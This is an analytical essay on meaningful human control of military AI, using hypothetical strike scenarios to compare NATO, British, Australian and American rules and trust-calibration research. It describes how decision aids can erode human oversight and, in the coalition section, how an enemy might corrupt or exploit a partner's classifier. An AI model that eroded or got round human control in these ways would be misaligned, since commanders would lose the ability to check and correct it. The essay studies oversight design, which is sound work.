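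Chiou and Lee point out in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems* that trust research had helped to explain when people rely on automation and when they comply with it. (Lee here is Jessica Lee of Arizona State University, not John Lee, who helped to define trust in 2004.) But most of that research assumed a capable machine, a well-defined task and a person supervising. All three assumptions hold less well for more capable and interactive AI systems.

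### Thirty seconds to approve a strike

In a hypothetical case, a headquarters decision aid identifies a truck as a missile launcher and recommends a strike. A staff officer has 30 seconds to approve or reject the strike before the truck enters a village, where the rules forbid an attack. Reading the recommendation takes 10 seconds, watching the live video takes 20, finding out how old the radar sighting behind the identification is takes 15, and asking whether anyone has moved into the nearby buildings takes 40. All four steps take 85 seconds, so an officer who reads the recommendation and watches the video has no time for the other two.

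Suppose 10 of every 200 recommendations are wrong, the video exposes five of the errors, and all the checks together expose nine. Approving all 200 would lead to ten wrong strikes. Watching the video first would reduce that to five, and making every check would reduce it to one.

The officer may know all these figures, and so have well-calibrated trust in the aid, but still not know which five strikes will be wrong. Rejecting everything that passes the video check would avoid all five but let 190 real launchers go. Another 55 seconds would prevent four of the five wrong strikes, but better calibration would prevent none unless the officer also knows the conditions in which the aid tends to fail.

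### What the NATO groups mean by control

The HFM panel began its work on meaningful human control with a small exploratory team. In 2021 it held a workshop, HFM-322, on what makes control meaningful, what affects it and how to design for it, with military scenarios as test cases. A task group, HFM-330, worked on the same subject for about four years. Its members came from seven countries and included Chris Miller, who had proposed giving explanations outside the mission instead of during it.

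*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by the Dstl researchers Boardman and McNeish, describes what the groups produced. HFM-330's working description of control is that people can make informed choices in time to influence an AI system, to bring about an effect they want or prevent one they do not. The exploratory team had already divided control into six dimensions, each a matter of degree. The table applies them to the officer with 30 seconds.

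| Dimension | The officer's position |
|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | Can approve or reject, but cannot choose another weapon or wait |
| Ability to affect the system | Can stop this strike, but cannot change how the aid picks targets |
| Time | Has 30 seconds and needs 85 |
| Understanding of the situation | Sees the truck, but not who is in the buildings |
| Understanding of the system | Does not know how old the radar sighting is |
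| Ability to predict | Knows how the aid performs on average, but not in today's smoke |

The officer has some control on most rows, but not enough on any of them. People at the UN talks on autonomous weapons call this nominal human control. A person is part of the system, mainly to satisfy a policy, but lacks the time, understanding or power to make an informed decision that affects the outcome. If the strike kills a family, the officer's approval will be on record, and they may take the blame for a decision that was hardly theirs. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone".

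Averaging scores on the six dimensions can overstate an officer's control, because a high score on one does not make up for a low score on another. An officer who understands a strike well and has ample time to consider it, but has no means of intervening, has no control over it, yet would still receive a respectable average. The lowest score would often be a better guide.

HFM-330 also used the six dimensions to draft system requirements that engineers could write into a contract and test. Under one of them, the system must give a trained person sufficient time to understand the situation and the system, predict what the system will do, decide and act. The group left each project to define "sufficient". For the launcher aid the figure would be 85 seconds, which trials with users could establish. The aid would then fail its acceptance test if it raised an alert with 30 seconds left. The builders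 could make its recommendations faster to check, for instance by showing the age of the radar sighting beside each one. They could also withhold recommendations that arrive too late for anybody to judge, though some launchers would then escape.

This partly answers a common complaint, reported by Boardman and McNeish, that meaningful human control is too vague for law or policy. They accept that deciding whether control exists in a given case is complicated. Filling in the blanks makes the requirement testable, but someone still has to choose the number, and a ministry in a hurry could choose a poor one.

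HFM-330's final report came out in January 2026. According to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, the group concluded that control is a property of the whole system of people, organisations and technology, and needs attention throughout the system's life. The report offers 17 possible approaches, from design practices to organisational training. It also includes a "holistic bowtie model", a diagram that connects the person and the machine to their organisation, their society and still larger systems. A project that cannot adopt all 17 approaches would need experiments to measure how much each one improves control.

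### Control and explanations in a Dutch triage experiment

TNO, the Dutch institute for applied research, does much of the country's defence research and had members in HFM-330. In 2021 TNO's Jasper van der Waa and colleagues reported an experiment on who controls a team's moral choices when one member is software. Health care professionals carried out simulated triage under time pressure and without the resources to follow every medical guideline for every patient, so they had to make some moral choices.

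The researchers compared three ways of dividing the work. In the first, the software advised and the person decided. In the second, the software and the person split the patients between them. In the third, the software decided while the person supervised and could step in. The software could explain its reasoning in all three.

The professionals found the simulation believable. They felt in control of whether the team behaved morally when they could quickly see the consequences of a choice, but less in control and less responsible when the consequences came much later. They made little use of the explanations during the task, though afterwards they called them useful. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest time pressure or over-trust in the software as possible reasons.

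The finding about explanations fits the British naval trial of 1993 and Chris Miller's case for moving explanations out of the mission. The finding about delay has wider consequences because it suggests that people feel less responsible for their choices as the effects become more distant, and many proposals for keeping control over fast systems involve making the important choices hours or months ahead.

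These results warrant some caution because the professionals reported how much control they felt, which can differ from how much they had. The officer who approves the strike may well feel responsible because the explosion follows within a minute, even though the approval added little. Triage also lacks an opponent who tries to mislead the software.

### Mayer's three categories

The launcher aid is the last in a chain of software systems. In *Trusting machine intelligence* (2023), Michael Mayer of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment argues that trust goes wrong in different ways at different points in that chain. He divides military AI into data integration and analysis, autonomous systems, and decision support, and argues that the possible consequences of badly calibrated trust increase in that order.

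Data analysis includes software that tunes a radar or sifts images on board a drone before sending them. Mayer observes that users often fail to notice such software because it is part of a larger system. They can then come to rely on it without anyone having decided that they should. An officer who takes a radar track for raw sensor data, when software has already interpreted it, won't think to ask whether the software was right.

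Autonomous systems include uncrewed aircraft that fly beside crewed ones. The people nearby know they are dealing with a machine, but they have trouble predicting what it will do. Mayer cites a 2016 report by a NATO-affiliated air power centre that reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that learn and so are no longer completely predictable. A pilot who expects such an aircraft to behave as it did last month may fly too close to it, while one who does not trust it to behave predictably will keep watching it, which adds to the workload it was supposed to reduce.

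The danger with decision support is that staffs will come to depend on it. Mayer expects this to happen because there will be too much information for them to understand in time without machines. He describes an American concept in which commanders choose from courses of action that an AI system has generated. A commander might compare these options sensibly and pick the best one, yet miss a better course that the system did not generate.

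Mayer adds that the categories build on each other. People who let autonomous vehicles operate among them already trust the software that processes the vehicles' sensor data, and a commander who accepts AI advice on the whole operation adds another layer of trust. In the launcher case, image software on a drone may have labelled the truck, the drone may have chosen which road to watch, and the aid then recommended the strike. An officer with 30 seconds can question the recommendation but has little chance to question the label or the choice of road.

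This layering also complicates Mayer's ranking by risk. If the image software mistakes a cement mixer for a launcher and somebody acts on it, that error is as deadly as a bad recommendation. The categories are more useful for choosing a remedy. Staff need to learn where the hidden software is, crews need practice with the vehicles, and commanders need time and a way to ask for options the software left out. Mayer calls for technical or doctrinal changes that suit each category.

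### The objection from RUSI and QinetiQ

In *Trust in AI*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI with the defence company QinetiQ, Balis and O'Neill (2022) argue that insisting on meaningful human control is no longer an adequate response. They say AI is advancing too quickly and will spread through too many of a headquarters' activities. In their view, more human oversight will not prevent accidental misuse, let alone deliberate misuse.

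They would rather build trust, which they define as positive expectations of how an AI system will behave, without reference to its motives. They distinguish five things a commander has to trust: the purpose of using AI, the inputs, the process, the outputs and the organisation around it. They consider the organisation the hardest and probably the most important.

The launcher aid's purpose is to find targets close to a village, and a commander might refuse to use AI for that at all. The inputs include the old radar sighting, the process is whatever labelled that sighting a launcher, and the output is the recommendation on the screen. Organisation covers everything from the officer's training to what happens to officers who reject three recommendations in a row.

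The way the headquarters is organised also explains why the last officer had only 30 seconds. If the aid produced its recommendation three minutes before the truck was due to reach the village, and two staff cells each spent 75 seconds on it, the officer would have 30 seconds left. Removing one cell would leave 105 seconds, enough for every check. Changing the software could not easily save as much time. Balis and O'Neill want armed forces to rethink the size, location and make-up of headquarters for reasons like this, and they complain that today's forces still resemble the professional armies that followed Napoleon.

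Yet the extra 75 seconds are valuable because they allow the officer to make an informed choice in time, which is nearly HFM-330's description of control. Balis and O'Neill argue persuasively against leaving a headquarters as it is and adding a person at the end to press a button, but they have less to offer against control as a goal. They also set aside ethical and legal issues, including whether a given person may lawfully be killed, to concentrate on how trust helps armed forces adopt AI. A staff might have good reason to trust its aid on all five counts and still have to account for this particular strike.

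The paper drew on published work and on interviews with experts and users between September 2021 and February 2022, and did not test any of the five dimensions on a working staff. QinetiQ sells technology to armed forces and so gains when they adopt more of it. The argument about headquarters may still be right, but QinetiQ's commercial interest is a reason to run trials of the smaller headquarters before anyone relaxes a rule about approval.

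### How defenders of control reply

Some defenders of meaningful human control see hurried decisions as the reason the concept is needed. In *Research handbook on meaningful human control of artificial intelligence systems*, Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues begin with a drone pilot who has a split second to decide on a strike, is unsure what is happening and relies heavily on the system's recommendation. They add that many AI systems are hard to understand by design. In their view, both problems threaten control, so designers need to attend to both.

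Jurriaan van Diggelen of TNO, summarising his research for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, argues that control extends over long periods and includes what several people do beforehand as well as what one of them does at the time. Boardman and McNeish note that real-time supervision may be impossible because an enemy has cut communications, a missile is arriving too quickly, or there are too many systems to watch. Control then depends on earlier decisions, including the choice of training data, the testing, the rules of engagement, and limits on where, when and how a system may act. Boardman and McNeish also cite the philosopher Steven Umbrello, who considers control over design stricter than control in use, because an operator who can intervene may not understand why the system behaves as it does.

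On the morning of the operation, a staff could apply this to the launcher aid by confining it to one stretch of road and having the software discard any recommendation based on a radar sighting more than two minutes old. A patrol could report every half hour on who was in the nearby buildings, and the aid would make no recommendations for any part of the road where people had moved in. The officer would then have to read the recommendation and watch the video, which takes exactly 30 seconds.

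All the checks would be complete, but one would rely on a patrol report that was 15 minutes old on average. If people move into a building on that road about once every ten hours, the report would be wrong about one time in 40. In a city under bombardment, with families moving every hour, it would be wrong far more often. Boardman and McNeish list rapid reassessment of control during an operation among the unsolved problems.

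Spreading control among many people also makes it harder to say who answers for the result. The engineer who set the two-minute limit, the planner who drew the boundary and the patrol leader all contributed to the strike, and the Dutch experiment suggests that those furthest from the explosion will feel least responsible for it. Boardman and McNeish ask for clear lines of accountability and warn that people may control each system in a network and still lose control of the whole. For example, two aids with sensible limits could each treat the other's report as independent confirmation of the same mistaken sighting.

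By 2024, the panel's discussion had spread well beyond weapons that fire by themselves. *Meaningful Human Control in Information Warfare*, NATO's summary of the symposium HFM-377, treats the speed and complexity of modern warfare as the real challenge, rather than the "killer robots" that people fear. A report from the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, describes a session on how decision-support systems can erode human control even when a person takes every decision, which is the position of the officer in the launcher case.

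### Meaningful human command

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), who are based in Australia, argue for dropping the word "control". They say that meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage them in detail, and that this limits what an armed force can do with machines as they become more capable.

Hepworth and colleagues base their alternative on the distinction between command and control in military doctrine. In the Australian version, commanders hold responsibility, authority and accountability, and their work is to decide and lead. Control is narrower and concerns how subordinates carry out orders. Many Western forces try to practise mission command, in which the commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and trusts subordinates to work out the rest. Their proposal treats the command of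 machines in a similar way.

In the launcher case, the commander would state an intent in the morning: stop launchers from reaching the village, strike none within 200 metres of an occupied building, and let a launcher escape if in doubt. The machine would strike launchers that clearly met these terms and refer the rest to the officer. The deadline would still be 30 seconds, but the officer would face it less often.

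How well that works depends on which cases the machine refers. Suppose it strikes 150 of the 200 targets on its own and refers the other 50, and the officer has time to watch each of their videos. If the ten errors are spread evenly, seven or eight are among the 150 that nobody checks, and the officer catches about half of the rest. That leaves nearly nine wrong strikes, compared with five when the officer watched every video. If all ten errors are among the 50, five get through, the same as before, and the officer saves 75 minutes. The scheme therefore depends, like level 3 transparency, on the machine identifying its own doubtful cases.

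Defenders of control could also object that this description of their view is out of date. HFM-330's definition covers choices made in advance, and Boardman and McNeish discuss limits of time, place and behaviour that resemble a commander's intent. In the launcher example, staffs from either school might issue the same morning orders. They would differ over strikes that met the terms of those orders. Followers of mission command would leave these strikes to the subordinate, while defenders of control would first want to know whether people could still foresee and prevent a bad one.

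Mission command is harder to extend to machines because it depends on mutual trust. Balis and O'Neill note that trust currently runs only from the person to the machine, since the machine forms no view of the person. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that the fit is imperfect, and that whether a machine can meet some of the principles of mission command depends on its capabilities and role.

Mission command relies on disciplined initiative, which requires subordinates to act on the purpose of an order when its wording no longer fits. A lieutenant ordered to destroy a truck-mounted launcher unless it was near buildings would also hold fire if a school bus pulled up beside it, and would expect to answer for that decision if the launcher then destroyed a bridge. A machine might hold fire too, if its developers had foreseen buses or it had learned to infer what commanders want. The commander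 would need to find out before the operation whether it would, because no one can hold the machine accountable afterwards.

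## What reached doctrine and rules, 2018–2026

Trust researchers can recommend that users learn where an aid fails, but a project team that is late and over budget may drop that training unless a rule requires it. Between 2018 and 2026, defence ministries and international bodies wrote several documents that share ideas with the research. Some set requirements and others only give advice, and often a single verb determines which.

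### A British concept, policy and directive

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (Joint Concept Note 1/18, 2018) is non-binding guidance for people who plan future forces. It argues that the use of robots and AI will be limited partly by "what actors trust their machines to do". It lists four influences on that trust: how well people understand a system's workings, how predictable the system is, how often they have seen it work, and the context. Context comes closest to calibration, and the note's example is a driver who takes more care on an icy road.

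They also warned that AI could filter information until only one option looked rational, leaving the operator with the "illusion of a human made decision". They suggested setting in advance how much control each person may have over a shared machine, to make sharing safer. For example, a watchkeeper in an operations room might be allowed to point an uncrewed aircraft's camera briefly, but not to fly the aircraft. They wanted people and AI systems to train together against thinking opponents to build trust and learn the systems' limits.

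The note covers only narrow AI, meaning software optimised for specific tasks, and states that its deductions would no longer hold if general AI arrived. It assumes that computers cope badly with ambiguity and unfamiliar problems, which was a fairer assumption in 2018 than it is now. The UK Ministry of Defence has not updated the note's web page since the month of publication. A later UK Government concept paper, *How do human machine teamed decision makers make decisions* (2024), similarly gives AI the analysis of complex problems and leaves people the uncertain decisions that call for creativity, intuition and experience.

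In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (June 2022), ministers committed to "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. This can mean a person supervising in real time or setting the system's limits beforehand. The ministry's example is a ship under attack by hypersonic missiles, which may need defences that fire faster than anyone could react. PACT's designers had made the same argument about flares. One of the policy's five ethical principles is that people must understand the AI systems they work with. Depending on the job, this may include knowing how a system fails and when not to use it.

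The UK Ministry of Defence turned these aims into detailed rules in its directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. The directive uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended good practice. The rules cover software that develops courses of action for commanders. They exclude common office tools when the material produced carries little risk, so a staff officer who uses an AI office assistant to summarise intelligence reports for a brigade commander first has to judge whether the summary is low-risk.

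JSP 936 contains the clearest official statement of the researchers' idea of calibrated trust. It calls for training to help users "calibrate their trust in the system under different use cases and conditions", which nearly matches the researchers' definition of calibration, including the part about conditions. It also explains that trust, as it uses the word, does not mean giving up control to AI.

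A cover note describes the directive as "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply. A team may also depart from a requirement if it assesses and manages the additional risk. Part 2, which contains the detailed guidance, is not public, according to the AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources*, part of a set of teaching materials made with Dstl.

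The published Part 1 is version 1.1, from November 2024. The UK Ministry of Defence committed to reviewing it at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. On the page introducing its 2025 progress report, the ministry still called Part 1 its principal policy framework for AI.

The UK Ministry of Defence's progress report, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), describes implementation as "at a formative stage". Seventeen commands and organisations, from the Army to the Hydrographic Office, had each appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, who submits a yearly assurance statement. More than half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The organisations write the statements themselves and report whether posts, processes and training exist, so an organisation could do well on all three even if its operators trusted their systems far too much.

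### Australia, NATO and the European Defence Agency

Under the Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), every AI capability has an Accountable Officer at each stage of its life. The department's examples of these officers are people who manage, sponsor or design a capability, not the commander who uses it. The officer chooses a "control model", such as having a person approve each action or supervise, and ensures that users are trained in proportion to the risk. Commanders remain accountable for their own decisions.

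When a system passes from one Accountable Officer to the next, the first must document its risks and limitations and explain them to the second. If testing shows that the aid that reads aircraft tracks fails under jamming, officials at the headquarters should therefore learn of it. But the handover is between officials, so a commander learns of the weakness only if the training covers it. The department writes about the public's trust in military AI but not about how far a user should trust a particular system.

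For *From Tools to Teammates* (2021), Neads, Galbreath and Farrell interviewed 17 serving Australian Army officers, from major to major general, about machines in command. They quoted the British concept note's line about what people trust machines to do, and argued that officers' shared beliefs affect whether an army makes good use of a technology. For example, French tanks in 1940 were in many respects better than German ones, but the French army had dismissed armoured manoeuvre because its officers doubted that short-service conscripts could carry out offensive operations. The paper appeared in an Australian Army series but does not represent official policy.

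NATO adopted six principles of responsible use for AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. It kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. Governability includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. None of the six concerns the user's trust directly, and each ally applies them through its own rules. The UK Ministry of Defence describes its own AI principles as closely aligned with NATO's. It reported in 2024 that a NATO review board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI.

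The European Defence Agency, through which EU member states cooperate on military equipment, published *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* in 2025. A case study for the paper follows a fictional drone operator who sees enemy armoured vehicles approaching. She can steer her drone into one by hand, but jamming may cut the signal. She can also let the drone finish the attack by itself, but it has trouble with dust and cannot tell friend from foe. After a colleague loses a drone to jamming, she chooses the autonomous mode. Her video cuts out, and a teammate tells her the vehicle has stopped.

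She had to choose without knowing how often the drone hits in dust, and she can learn little from her success, because a method that works three times in ten will often work on a single try. The agency's working group recommends that the display estimate the drone's chance of success in the current conditions. It also recommends training on the system's limits, and rules agreed before the mission, since nobody can abort an attack after the link fails. Ministries are not required to follow these recommendations.

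### From recommendation to rule

The table follows five recommendations from the research into these documents.

| Recommendation | Evidence behind it | Who took it up | Duty or advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrate trust continuously | HFM-247's call for more research, and later a Canadian model applied to five people's flight records | JSP 936: teams monitor a system's performance and surroundings during use | Duty to watch the machine; none to watch the user's trust |
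| Train for calibration | Findings on mission planning and debriefing, and an expert at Jervis Bay who wanted more practice | JSP 936, the Australian Department of Defence and the European Defence Agency | Training is a duty in the UK and Australia; using it to calibrate trust is British and European advice |
| Show uncertainty | A US Army experiment in which fuller displays improved decisions | JSP 936: models should provide measures of uncertainty that users understand | Advice |
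| Agree authority in advance | PACT, and its successor at Jervis Bay, neither compared with an alternative in a controlled trial | The British policy of 2022 and JSP 936: teams analyse who does what in every mode and state where people are involved | Duty in the UK |
| Test people and system together | Jervis Bay and Intelligent Ship, where trust varied in ways that tests of software alone would miss | JSP 936: users take part in development and testing, including after an AI system is retrained | Duty in the UK, with no pass mark for trust |

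The strength of the evidence does not explain which recommendations became duties. A small controlled experiment in simulation supports showing uncertainty, but that recommendation remained advice. Agreeing authority in advance became a duty without such an experiment. A likely reason is that a ministry has to know who is responsible for a strike, whatever the experiments show. Inspectors can also check a written division of tasks, but there is no agreed way to check whether an operator's trust is well placed.

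Some of the duties are loosely defined. For example, teams must monitor an AI system's performance "at an appropriate rate", but they choose the rate. Suppose an aid makes 20 recommendations a day and jamming cuts its accuracy from 95% to 60%, so its daily errors rise from one to eight. A team that checks every evening would let through about seven extra errors, while a team that checks monthly may let through 210. Both would comply with the directive if their organisation judged the rate appropriate. Evening checks also work only if someone can tell by then which recommendations were wrong, and in command that may take weeks.

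The advice on training is even easier to set aside, because planners are advised only to consider users' need to calibrate their trust. A planner with a two-day course could consider this, decide there was no time, and arguably have followed the advice. The directive does require training and supervision until staff are competent. Calibration would become part of that duty if the ministry defined competence to include knowing the conditions in which a system fails. When it issued the directive, however, the ministry had no set competency profiles for AI-specific roles.

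*Principles into Practice*, a teaching card in the AI Knowledge Tree from Dstl's educational partners, lists training and transparent design as parts of JSP 936 that respond to concerns about trusting autonomous weapons. The card uses "mandates" for training and "emphasizes" for transparency, which matches the table. A project team that reads only the card could still miss that the two differ in force.

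### Three phrases and one approval

Governments have not agreed on a term for the role people must keep as machines take on more tasks. Boardman and McNeish collected the wording used in debates about autonomous weapons and found five adjectives, such as "meaningful" and "sufficient", and nine nouns, such as "control", "judgment" and "agency", which can form 45 different phrases. The three that matter most for the allies are "meaningful human control", the UK's "context-appropriate human involvement" and the US "appropriate levels of human judgment".

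A hypothetical strike approval shows how they differ. A decision aid identifies a building as an enemy command post and recommends that a brigade commander fire artillery at it. The enemy will probably move out in ten minutes. The staff need four minutes to check the radio intercepts and drone image behind the identification, and another five to estimate the harm to civilians.

Under HFM-330's working description of meaningful human control, the commander needs to be able to make an informed choice in time to affect the outcome. The checks take nine minutes, so the commander can meet that test with a minute to spare if the staff can explain what they found and the commander is free to refuse. If the enemy were leaving in six minutes, the commander, like the officer with 30 seconds to judge the launcher strike, would have control only if somebody had done part of the checking earlier.

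The British phrase applies to the arrangements for the whole system. Before anyone uses the aid, the team responsible must state where people are involved in each agreed use and who is accountable. The team could rely on the commander approving every target or, for a weapon with preset limits, on the commander having marked an area and the kinds of building the system may attack. In that case, a six-minute deadline would not automatically be a failure. If the brigade moved from farmland into a city, the team would have to review the arrangement.

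The British and NATO terms have since moved closer together. In JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence describes meaningful human control as its aim and context-appropriate involvement as the means to it. The ministry's progress report a year later instead emphasises the person as the "accountable actor" who must meet the legal obligations of a particular role. These are different tests, because a person can be held accountable while having very little control, a position known as a "moral crumple zone".

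The American phrase comes from Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 and concerns judgement about the use of force. Our commander could satisfy it by weighing the value of the command post against the expected harm and deciding to fire, even without knowing how the aid had labelled the building. The phrase doesn't specify how much the commander must know, because the appropriate level varies. Oktenli (2026) reports in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* that official US guidance describes the standard as deliberately flexible, and that the US rejects the phrase "meaningful human control". The directive deals with weapon systems, so it may not cover an aid that only recommends targets.

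| | What it asks about the commander | With ten minutes | With six minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Can the commander make an informed choice in time? | Yes, barely | No, unless somebody did part of the checking earlier |
| Context-appropriate human involvement | Did the team decide where people come in, and does that suit this use? | Yes, if the stated arrangement includes these checks | Possibly, if limits set beforehand cover this building |
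| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Does the commander exercise enough judgement over the use of force? | Yes | Probably, if the commander weighs the value and the harm |

A good commander might act the same way under all three phrases, but the design of the aid would differ. Under the first phrase, engineers would have a reason to deliver the recommendation earlier or make its sources faster to check. Under the British phrase, they would agree limits for each kind of operation with the commander's staff. Under the American phrase, they would concentrate on presenting the military value and the likely harm clearly, and could reasonably put less effort into explaining the identification.

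### Whose authority applies

Differences between national rules matter more when allies connect their systems. Oktenli argues that NATO has largely succeeded in making allied machines work together but has not settled the authority under which they act. An attack may now involve several linked systems, such as one that finds the target, a decoy that draws enemy fire and a weapon that strikes. If these belong to three allies, one might require a person to authorise each strike, another might allow machines to strike on their own within an approved area, and the third might treat the same strike as routine self-defence that needs no specific authorisation. The linked systems could then attack before anyone asked which rule applied.

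Responsibility would then be hard to assign. Oktenli names three candidates: the state whose weapon fired, the state whose sensors supplied the target, and the commander whose network settings determined the threshold for attacking. No allied rule establishes in advance which of them is responsible. A cautious government could learn afterwards that it had taken part in a strike its own rules forbade.

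Oktenli argues that having a coalition commander who decides does not solve the problem, because allies link autonomous systems precisely to act faster than a commander can. NATO's targeting procedure, by contrast, moves through phases with decision points for the commander. Oktenli's argument is strongest for missile defence and attacks lasting seconds. It is weaker in a headquarters where a commander has ten minutes, though even there the commander may not know which nation's rule a decision aid applied when it selected the target. Oktenli presents the problem as increasingly foreseeable but not yet a crisis.

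NATO's principles do not determine whose threshold applies when several nations' systems act as one, because two allies can each keep their systems accountable and governable while setting different thresholds. British rules do not settle this either. Before British forces use AI developed abroad, a responsible officer must be satisfied that it meets UK policy. When the UK shares its own AI, the officer should check as far as possible that the partner will use it in line with that policy.

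Oktenli proposes that each state declare its threshold in machine-readable form before a shared system enters service. The system would apply the most restrictive threshold declared and record which one it used when it acted, as evidence for any later inquiry. Allies would also rehearse disagreements over thresholds in their exercises.

The restrictive default protects cautious governments, but it could lead to deaths when allies are under attack. For example, a warship's own government might allow its defences to fire automatically, while another ally in the network requires a person's approval. If approval takes 20 seconds and a missile is 15 seconds away, the most restrictive rule would make the system hold fire until the missile had hit. Allies could exempt self-defence, but they would first have to agree on what it covers. In Oktenli's own example, one ally counts a strike as self-defence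 while another would want a person to authorise it.

Thresholds differ in kind as well as strictness. One ally may limit the area and another the type of target, so a shared system would have to satisfy both. If five allies' rules each permitted 80% of possible strikes and the exclusions were unrelated, only about a third of strikes would satisfy all five. That share would be higher if the allies excluded mostly the same strikes, but they would have to compare their rules in detail to find out. Some may refuse, since an enemy who learned the thresholds could plan around them.

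Exercises avoid most of these objections. They can use invented thresholds that reveal nothing secret, and they can show a coalition commander what happens when a shared system stops because one nation's rule forbids the next step. They would also give staff practice in recognising such a stop, which could look exactly like a fault on a screen.

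## Trusting a partner nation's AI in coalition headquarters, 2016–2026

In a coalition headquarters, an officer may have to act on the output of software that another country built. The officer usually cannot inspect the training data, and the developers may have tested the software to a standard that the officer's own country doesn't share. Coalitions can also form quickly, which leaves the staff little time to learn how the software fails. These difficulties add to the differing national thresholds for machine action that Oktenli described.

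Suppose a partner reports that its vehicle-recognition software is right 92% of the time. The software is right 95% of the time in open country and 40% in woodland, but only 5% of the test images showed woodland. The coalition then fights where 60% of sightings are in woodland, and accuracy drops to 62%, even though the partner reported its figure honestly and nobody changed the software. An officer who could examine the test images would have expected the drop, but one who has only the 92% figure will start with far too much trust in the software.

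Experience would correct this in time. An officer needs to check about 25 results against what was really there to have a good chance of telling software that is right 70% of the time from software that is right 90% of the time. Checking 25 results in each of five combinations of terrain and weather would take two months in a headquarters that can confirm two sightings a day.

Lin-Greenberg (2020) warned in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* that some allies will have no military AI, and that those who do will face political barriers to sharing the sensitive data needed to develop and run it. Allies without AI depend most on their partners' systems and probably have the fewest specialists who could examine them. Lin-Greenberg also expected rivals to use AI to deceive coalitions. Staff who cannot see a partner's data are unlikely to notice if an opponent has tampered with it.

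### The British and American proposal for rapid calibration

From 2016, the US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence funded a research alliance on analysing information in coalitions. Its members included Dstl, IBM and several universities. In *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (2020), Tomsett, Preece and colleagues set out the alliance's case for helping people calibrate their trust within a single decision.

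Tomsett and colleagues described a coalition in which many small AI services, owned by different partners, run on low-power devices near the fighting. The services an analyst can reach change with location, priorities and the state of the network. There is no time to label new data for retraining, the situation drifts away from the training data, and the enemy tries to corrupt what the services receive. Practice with one service may therefore be of little use the next day. They concluded that each service should give its user the reasons for every answer and show how uncertain that answer is.

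Their example is an analyst who uses a partner's image classifier to identify enemy vehicles. The classifier labels a vehicle, and its explanation highlights the camouflage. The analyst knows that the enemy paints several patterns on every type of vehicle, so camouflage is a poor reason for the label. The analyst rejects the label and remembers the weakness. Later, a vehicle appears in a pattern the enemy has just introduced. This time the classifier flags the image as unlike anything in its training data, so the analyst ignores the label. An explanation alone could have misled the analyst here, because a classifier's explanations mean little for images very different from its training data.

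The second warning depends on separating two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the case itself, as when a familiar vehicle is half hidden. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Tomsett and colleagues considered several ways to estimate epistemic uncertainty, including evidential learning, in which the classifier produces an amount of evidence for each possible label instead of only a percentage. In a common version with two labels, the chance of "tank" is the evidence for "tank" plus 1, divided by the total evidence plus 2. Epistemic uncertainty is 2 divided by that same sum.

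| Image | Evidence for tank | Evidence for truck | Chance of tank | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view of a familiar tank | 18 | 0 | 95% | 10% |
| Familiar vehicle half hidden by a wall | 9 | 9 | 50% | 10% |
| Vehicle in an unknown camouflage pattern | 0 | 0 | 50% | 100% |

An ordinary percentage would make the last two images look the same, but the analyst should treat them differently, perhaps by moving the camera for the hidden vehicle and asking a human specialist about the unknown pattern.

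These uncertainty figures are hard to compare between partners. With 12 possible labels, the formula becomes 12 divided by the sum of the total evidence and 12. Eight units of evidence then give an epistemic uncertainty of 60%, compared with 20% for a two-label classifier with the same evidence. An analyst who switched between the two services could easily mistake the 12-label classifier for the weaker system, when it is only sorting vehicles into finer categories. Tomsett and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates depend heavily on the designers' starting assumptions and that it is hard even to define a test of whether they are right.

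The enemy can also exploit the warnings. If the enemy repainted all its vehicles, the classifier might report high uncertainty about every one. Each warning would be correct, but the coalition would have lost the use of the classifier.

### Evidence for the proposal

Tomsett and colleagues reported no experiment, and the research they reviewed only partly supported their argument. Many methods for explaining a neural network's answer after it is given were hard to validate, and some failed basic checks. Explanations tended to make people trust conventional decision aids too much, and some early results suggested that they do the same with AI. An earlier survey had found no systematic studies of how epistemic uncertainty affects decisions. People reason poorly with probabilities but better with frequencies, so an analyst may find "wrong in three of the last ten images like this one" more useful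 than "70% confident".

The camouflage example also depends on what the analyst knows. A newcomer who assumed that each type of vehicle had its own pattern would find the same explanation convincing and trust the wrong label more. In a coalition, the officer who knows that this assumption is wrong may work for a different nation in a different building.

The alliance hoped eventually to let people correct a system as well as question it, an idea it called human-agent knowledge fusion. The analyst could then tell the classifier that camouflage does not indicate vehicle type. The alliance's follow-up paper, *Towards human-agent knowledge fusion (HAKF) in support of distributed coalition teams* (2020), lists a platform for experiments on explainable AI in coalitions, then still under review. Corrections raise another problem for coalitions. If one nation's analyst can change a shared classifier,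 what other nations' analysts have learned about its errors may no longer hold.

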